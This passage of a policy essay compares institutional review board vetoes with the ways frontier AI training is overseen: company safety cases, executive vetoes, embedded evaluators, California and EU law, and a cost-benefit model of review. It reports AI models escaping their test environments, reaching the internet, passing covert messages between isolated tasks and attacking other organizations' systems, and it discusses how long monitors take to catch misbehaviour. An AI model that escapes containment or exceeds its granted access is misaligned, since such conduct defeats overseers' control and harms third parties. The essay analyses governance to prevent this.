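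Congress could not do much at short notice either. A senator can embarrass a company with a letter but cannot use one to halt its training. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked for answers within about two weeks and argued for mandatory independent audits.

### A second pause and the September guidelines

In September, after the August restart, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, probably including the large run.

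On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access for frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. They found problems including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that were meant to be isolated. It was better to find these weaknesses in a deliberate test than in another company's servers, but OpenAI again decided for itself when the defences were good enough to resume.

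During the second pause, OpenAI set out a procedure much closer to an IRB's. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

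The fullest account of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, also on Wallstreetcn. The team responsible for a run must argue that it is safe on three grounds:

- The training will not teach the model to misbehave, for instance because staff have repaired tasks that reward cheating.
- The model cannot escape from its isolated environment, even if one layer of security fails.
- Monitors will catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run will pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

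Another employee then looks for holes in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

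A single objection from these reviewers stops a run, which is in some ways stricter than an IRB's majority vote. The dissent report also addresses a weakness of many boards, whose members often approve a study without discussing its risks.

The reviewers are much less independent, however, because all of them are executives of the company. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), adds that the research leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but some of the people with a veto would still be judging their own department's work. An IRB would not let an investigator in that position vote.

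The published accounts also leave out what happens if the chief executive disagrees with a veto. The Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive "all final decisions", and nothing in the accounts removes that power. Unless OpenAI rules out an override, the vetoes bind the training team but not the chief executive. The board committee could still see the safety case and might step in. OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

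OpenAI has also made it faster to carry out a decision to stop. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. But a model could keep going for about an hour after OpenAI spots suspicious activity. Under the monitoring rules from August, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. If the attack on Hugging Face was spread evenly over 48 hours, the agents took about 350 actions an hour, so a similar attack could do damage before anyone stopped it.

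Control Room is also designed to stop model output if the system itself fails. Section 46.112 sets the same default, but OpenAI has not applied it to its Safety Advisory Group.

In November OpenAI suggested that all developers be required to show that their safeguards work before they move past agreed levels of ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026), a news briefing, points out that the proposal does not say who would verify this. If each developer verified its own safeguards, the shared rule would have the same gap as OpenAI's internal rule.

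### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic and Meta accidentally left models in test environments that were not isolated, and that those models, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability and whether its safeguards were adequate. Before deploying it, they had to tell the board of directors and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This gave the board a chance to object, but the policy did not require its approval. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so an internal reviewer who wanted to stop a run would now have fewer commitments to cite. The organizers of a statement from the Center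 for AI Safety criticized the decision that November.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave committees a larger role. When tests showed that a model was nearing a dangerous level of ability, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council had to review and approve the plan for dealing with it. The framework did not state whether Google's executives could go ahead if the council refused. Google's leadership could also change the committees or the framework, as it could with the review committee that DeepMind used for research projects.

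### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators unusually deep access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

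These evaluators can find out far more than most IRBs do about the studies they approve. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had already investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI and published their findings in August. But neither company announced that its evaluators could stop a run or a release. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to train further, it could tell the company and eventually the public, but the company could lawfully continue.

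Publication still gives the evaluators some influence, because a developer that ignores a clear warning will have to explain itself to customers, investors and legislators. But publicity, like the public advice in OpenAI's plan for CAISI, cannot undo a catastrophe. Published findings may also be redacted. In November METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about how fast Anthropic's AI research was accelerating, because it might help other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers then have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the support for it.

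Like Google's external council, these agreements last only as long as the companies involved want them to. The companies announced them as their own initiatives, and a developer could end one without losing its right to train models.

### What governments can do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official has to approve a training run or a release.

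The Act could nonetheless put some legal force behind an internal veto. If a developer's published framework said that no frontier run may continue over the objection of its head of safety, and the chief executive overruled an objection, the company would be breaking its framework and could face a penalty. OpenAI has not made this commitment. Its framework for California leaves the details of who decides to the other document, which assigns the decision to the chief executive. A developer can also change its framework. OpenAI promises to publish and justify any material update within 30 days of making it, so the explanation may come after the change.

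The maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a frontier run can cost. A chief executive who expected to lose months of work by stopping might be willing to pay it, though the bad publicity could cost more.

The European Union has stronger powers over models on its market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. A developer that signs the code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, judges its model against them, and sends a report to the European Commission's AI Office, but it does not need permission to release the model.

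Once a model is on the European market, the Commission can request under Article 93 of the Act that its developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer's chief executive cannot overrule the Commission, though the company can go to court. This power would not have stopped the July test, because OpenAI's models did their damage before the company had released them.

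The US government has intervened more directly at least once, when it restricted Anthropic's Fable in 2026, as the Center for AI Safety reported in the newsletter that also described the Great American AI Act. Officials can evidently hold back a model even though Congress has not created an approval system. Unless the government publishes its criteria for such restrictions, as it does for IRB decisions, developers can't know in advance how to satisfy them, and the public can't tell whether officials are acting for safety or for some other reason.

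The table sets these powers beside an IRB's.

| Reviewer | Trigger | Power | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | Covered research on people | Can refuse or suspend a study | No official of the institution |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Deployment of a model that may reach a risk threshold | Recommends | The chief executive or a designee |
| OpenAI's senior reviewers, under the September guidelines | Frontier reinforcement learning run | Each can veto the run | Not stated, but the chief executive keeps the final say under the Preparedness Framework |
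| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety and security concerns | Can halt a release, and possibly training | Apparently not the chief executive, but the contract is unpublished |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Model near a risk threshold | Decide together | The policy required notice to the board, not its approval |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils, under the February 2025 framework | Model near a risk threshold | Approve the response plan | Not stated |
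| Embedded evaluators | Work within the agreed access | Publish findings, with some redactions | The developer may proceed regardless |
| California, under SB 53 | Missing report or broken framework | Can seek a penalty | A court decides |
| European Commission | Risk from a model on the EU market | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | Only a court |

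## The argument for copying the veto, premise by premise

Most of the people who can stop a training run today work for the company that wants to carry it out. The argument for giving an outside board an IRB's veto over such runs has five premises:

1. Developers, like investigators, gain from going ahead, so they should not be the only judges of the risk.
2. Nobody can undo some of the possible harms, so review must come first.
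3. A refusal that a company's leaders cannot overrule protects people better than advice does.
4. Competent reviewers exist and can see what they need to see.
5. The harm the board prevents is greater than the cost of having it.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) pairs features of IRB review with counterparts for AI, such as funding that depends on accepting a veto. But its counterpart to prior review takes place before a developer publishes a model, so the argument for a veto over training needs more support.

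### Developers gain from going ahead

The heads of the leading companies largely accept this premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that worsens AI's risks, and called for slower progress. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all lead competing developers, supported the proposal. Quartz read an earlier Amodei essay as arguing that the prize is so large that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down.

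Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race but objects to letting Amodei or anyone else in the industry police it. Anthropic was then ahead of OpenAI, had made a profit two quarters in a row, and was promoting a potential $30 trillion market before its sale of shares.

Amodei replies that companies also compete to be responsible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of some good practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. This may well spread cheap, visible practices such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to make a company abandon a training run that has cost hundreds of millions of dollars, especially if recruits never hear about the run.

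A better objection is that developers have more to fear than investigators do. The cardiologist doesn't take the heart drug, but an AI company's staff would suffer in a worldwide catastrophe along with everyone else, which gives them a real reason to be careful. However, if several companies estimate the same danger, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and its estimate may be low because it is wrong. Even Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes licensing models, concedes in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the present system relies mainly on "faith in the frontier labs".

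### Harms that nobody can undo

Governments often let people act and make them pay for any harm afterwards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts this as the usual approach but makes an exception for harm too large for anyone to compensate. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its owners can lose only the $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit makes them consider at most a tenth of the harm.

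*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. It calculates the expected harm from an AI agent by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and how far the harm spreads. People can catch harmful actions, undo the damage, or take away the agent's ability to cause it. When the harm is irreversible, the first two cannot substitute for the third.

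The law scholar Matthew Scherer, quoted in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), adds that people may struggle to limit the harm an AI system causes once it exists, but that this doesn't make its development any harder to regulate beforehand.

Others would rely on liability. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) want it to be the key form of regulation, with responsibility divided carefully between the companies that develop AI and those that deploy it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated review cannot reliably foresee harms that appear only when people use a system. Ball's objection is more political: he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public should have an impulse and the government should respond to it.

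These objections are convincing for most harms AI might cause, such as bad medical advice, because courts can order compensation and officials can learn from the cases. They are not convincing for a disaster that leaves nobody able to pay or to learn. A country can also use both approval and liability, which exist side by side in many industries, as Carpenter and Ezell point out.

This premise supports requiring approval before each irreversible step, which may come after training starts, such as connecting a half-trained model to the internet or publishing the weights. It supports requiring approval before training starts only if a run could become dangerous before anyone had time to stop it.

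### When a veto is better than advice

A veto matters only when the company's leaders disagree with the reviewers. If the reviewers are right, as the Zurich committee was about the Reddit experiment, only a veto prevents the harm, but if the leaders are right, it stops a good run. The premise depends on who is more often right and which mistake is worse. Both considerations favour the veto if the leaders profit from going ahead and the harm would be permanent.

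In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models with aircraft and says the government should be able to block or reverse their release. This power would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He has not asked for the same power over training, and says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Belfield is more open to a veto over training, as the last stage of a gradual scheme.

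Critics fear that a veto would turn into licensing at officials' discretion, and events in 2026 gave them some grounds. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. The Hoover Institution notes that the order explicitly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. But by the end of the month, the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request.

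Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, called this a "de facto" licensing system in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He complained that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it, so the officials would refuse every request. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the government had still not published its framework in October and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech.

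These are good reasons to reject a veto with no written limits, but not one limited, as an IRB's is, by published criteria and a duty to give reasons. A veto over training runs should also have a deadline. Otherwise, a board can block a run without giving reasons by delaying its decision indefinitely.

Reviewers with a veto might also learn less, because a company may be more guarded with people who can stop its runs than with evaluators like METR's, who can only report. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for evaluators who work inside a company. Those supervisors have legal powers as well as access, so reviewers can have both if the law requires it.

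### What reviewers can find out

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make a detailed case that outsiders can do this work. They point out that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. They describe four levels of assurance for AI audits:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice.
- At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the whole organization.
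- At level 3, they take still less for granted.
- At level 4, they can rule out serious deception by the company.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a board created now would have to trust the company on some important matters. IRBs have to trust researchers in the same way, and Jesse Gelsinger's death showed what can happen when researchers do not report what they have seen.

Expertise is also scarce. Most people who have trained a frontier model work for a company that trains them. Ball doubts that a government agency could attract such people with public salaries and slow purchasing rules. He also notes that in 2026 CAISI hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that senior officials fired him within days.

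Ball would instead have the government license private auditors, who could pay more and buy computing power quickly. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) questions how independent these auditors would be. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditing and industry in either direction.

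The shortage may be less serious than it sounds, because only a few companies carry out the largest runs, and a few dozen full-time specialists might be enough to review them. Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. A reviewer who owns shares in the applicant has a reason to approve its run, while one on leave from a competitor has a reason to refuse it and could pass the applicant's secrets to that competitor. An IRB's recusal rule would keep both from voting. The board would then have to rely on academics, nonprofit testers, and former employees who have sold their shares.

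Even the best experts cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Lorica also asks what a ban on self-improving AI would cover, since a developer might use a coding agent just to tidy up its training software. IRB members have to decide for themselves whether a study's risks are "reasonable". For AI, where the public bears the risk, legislators should set the limit and leave the board to judge whether a run stays within it.

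### Whether the board is worth its cost

Nobody has the data to settle the last premise, but a formula shows what it depends on. The value of reviewing one run is:

p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·B − D

The first term, the harm prevented, is the product of p, the chance that the run would do grave harm; s, the share of such runs that the board stops; and L, the loss that one would cause. A dangerous run that the board makes safe by demanding changes counts as stopped. The second term is the loss from wrong refusals, where f is the share of harmless runs that the board refuses and B is the benefit lost when it refuses one. D is the loss from delay, which the developer bears whatever the board decides.

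All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe one cautious board that reviews both a survey study and a training run.

| | Survey study | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of grave harm (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dangerous projects stopped (s) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from a dangerous project (L) | $1 million | $10 trillion |
| Harmless projects refused (f) | 10% | 10% |
| Benefit of a harmless project (B) | $50,000 | $10 billion |
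| Cost of delay (D) | $2,000 | $500 million |
| Value of review | −$6,495 | About +$3.5 billion |

For the survey, the board prevents $500 of expected harm at a cost of about $5,000 in lost research and $2,000 in delay. For the training run, it prevents $5 billion of expected harm at a cost of about $1 billion in lost benefits and $500 million in delay. The board is equally cautious and accurate in both cases, but it is worth having only for the training run, because the possible loss there is 1,000 times the benefit, compared with 20 times for the survey. Critics of IRBs can therefore be right that boards are too cautious about surveys, but the same criticism may not apply to AI.

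The result is very sensitive to p and s, though. This table gives the value of review in billions of dollars, with the other invented numbers for the training run unchanged.

| Chance of grave harm (p) | Board stops 50% of dangerous runs | Board stops 10% | Board stops 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | +48.5 | +8.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | +3.5 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −1.5 |

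Nobody has measured either number for AI, and the share of dangerous studies that IRBs stop is still unmeasured after half a century. So a supporter and an opponent of the veto can agree on everything else and still reach opposite conclusions.

A high estimate of the danger does not necessarily favour a board. At a risk of one in a hundred, even a board that refused a tenth of all runs at random would produce a net gain of $8.5 billion, because the average run would do far more harm than good. Banning such runs until someone made them safer would be better still. At one in a thousand, a ban would gain almost nothing, because the expected harm and benefit are nearly equal. The board's value at that level comes only from its ability to tell dangerous runs from harmless ones.

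Whether review is worth its cost also depends on the size of the loss it could prevent. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the loss were $300 billion, a board that stopped half of dangerous runs would pay for itself only if at least about one run in a hundred would otherwise cause such a disaster. The argument for a costly board therefore depends mostly on catastrophes much larger than $300 billion.

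People also disagree about how much delay would cost developers. In *What Should Be Done*, Ball says that developers recover a large part of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting hurts. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of approval systems comes from the tests that regulators require rather than from the decision itself. A developer that would have run those tests anyway loses less, and it might lose very little of its time in the lead if the rule delayed all its competitors equally.

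### Rivals who keep going

The formula assumes that when the board stops a run, nobody else trains a similar model. This is less of a problem for IRBs, because the Common Rule binds every institution that takes research money from the federal agencies that follow it. A university with a strict board may lose some work to one with a lenient board, but not to a federally funded university with no review at all. But an AI developer that accepted a veto on its own could lose its lead to a company that had not.

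If rivals replace half of the refused runs, dangerous and harmless alike, the value of review in the invented example falls from $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion. It reaches zero if they replace seven out of eight, or a smaller share if they are less careful.

Within one country, a law that binds every developer would largely solve this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules, before any international agreement, may be good. Companies would find it hard to do the same by themselves because, according to Amodei, some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

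The government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. On 29 September 2026, technology leaders met President Trump at the White House to agree on an accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their own boards, and that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Until the accord is binding, a careful company that stops has no assurance that its competitors will stop too.

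A national law would not bind developers abroad. White reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down. Anthropic insists that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

This is a serious objection to a board that would refuse many runs or take months to review each one. It is weaker against a board that usually decides within two weeks, since a country several months ahead could wait that long and still be ahead. A country also gains little from finishing first if its model escapes or a rival steals it.

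*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explores a more ambitious answer, in which AI chips would work only under rules that several governments had approved. If every government had to approve changes, any one of them could halt the whole industry. The paper suggests this might be good, because AI development would then need the consent of all major parties. Alternatively, a set number of governments could approve new rules, and any government that disagreed could switch its chips to a stricter set of basic rules. But the paper predicts that major states would refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

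### Models that change faster than boards meet

Many IRBs meet once or twice a month, but developers already update their models almost weekly, according to Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball expects that weights may eventually change continuously and differ for every user. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

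This is more of a problem for reviewing models in use than for reviewing training runs, since a large run has a starting date and lasts for weeks or months. A board that left routine changes to the engineers could still set firm limits, such as requiring that Larkfield's model have no internet access and stay below an agreed score on hacking tests. If the model broke either limit, the run would stop automatically until the board had reviewed it. The board would need members on call, since a monthly meeting would be far too slow. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

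*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that regulators oversee large developers rather than particular models. An auditor could then examine a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making without having to decide which version of a model it was looking at. This is a sensible way to find problems, but someone still needs the power to stop a dangerous run.

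In the 2025 paper, Ball proposed making such oversight optional. Developers that met a private body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over what their users did with their models, but a company with a risky plan could stay out. By 2026, Ball was willing to consider letting governments require the largest developers to have a certificate. A certificate that a company needs to operate amounts to a veto over the whole company. Officials would hesitate to withdraw it over one bad training run, so a power to stop a single run would be easier to use.

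### Review that turns into paperwork

A board could keep its veto but stop paying attention to danger. IRBs have spent much of their effort on consent forms, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* warns that underfunded boards may miss harms or come to serve their institution's interests. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise". AI developers would find the paperwork easy to produce, since their models can write a polished safety case in minutes.

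Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They also want auditors to choose their own tests instead of just checking the company's. Both ideas would help a board that could refuse training runs. The overseer could also test the board by occasionally sending it a safety case with a serious flaw, much as GAO did with its fake gel, but with the government's permission and no real run at stake. The share of flawed cases that the board caught would be a first rough measure of s.
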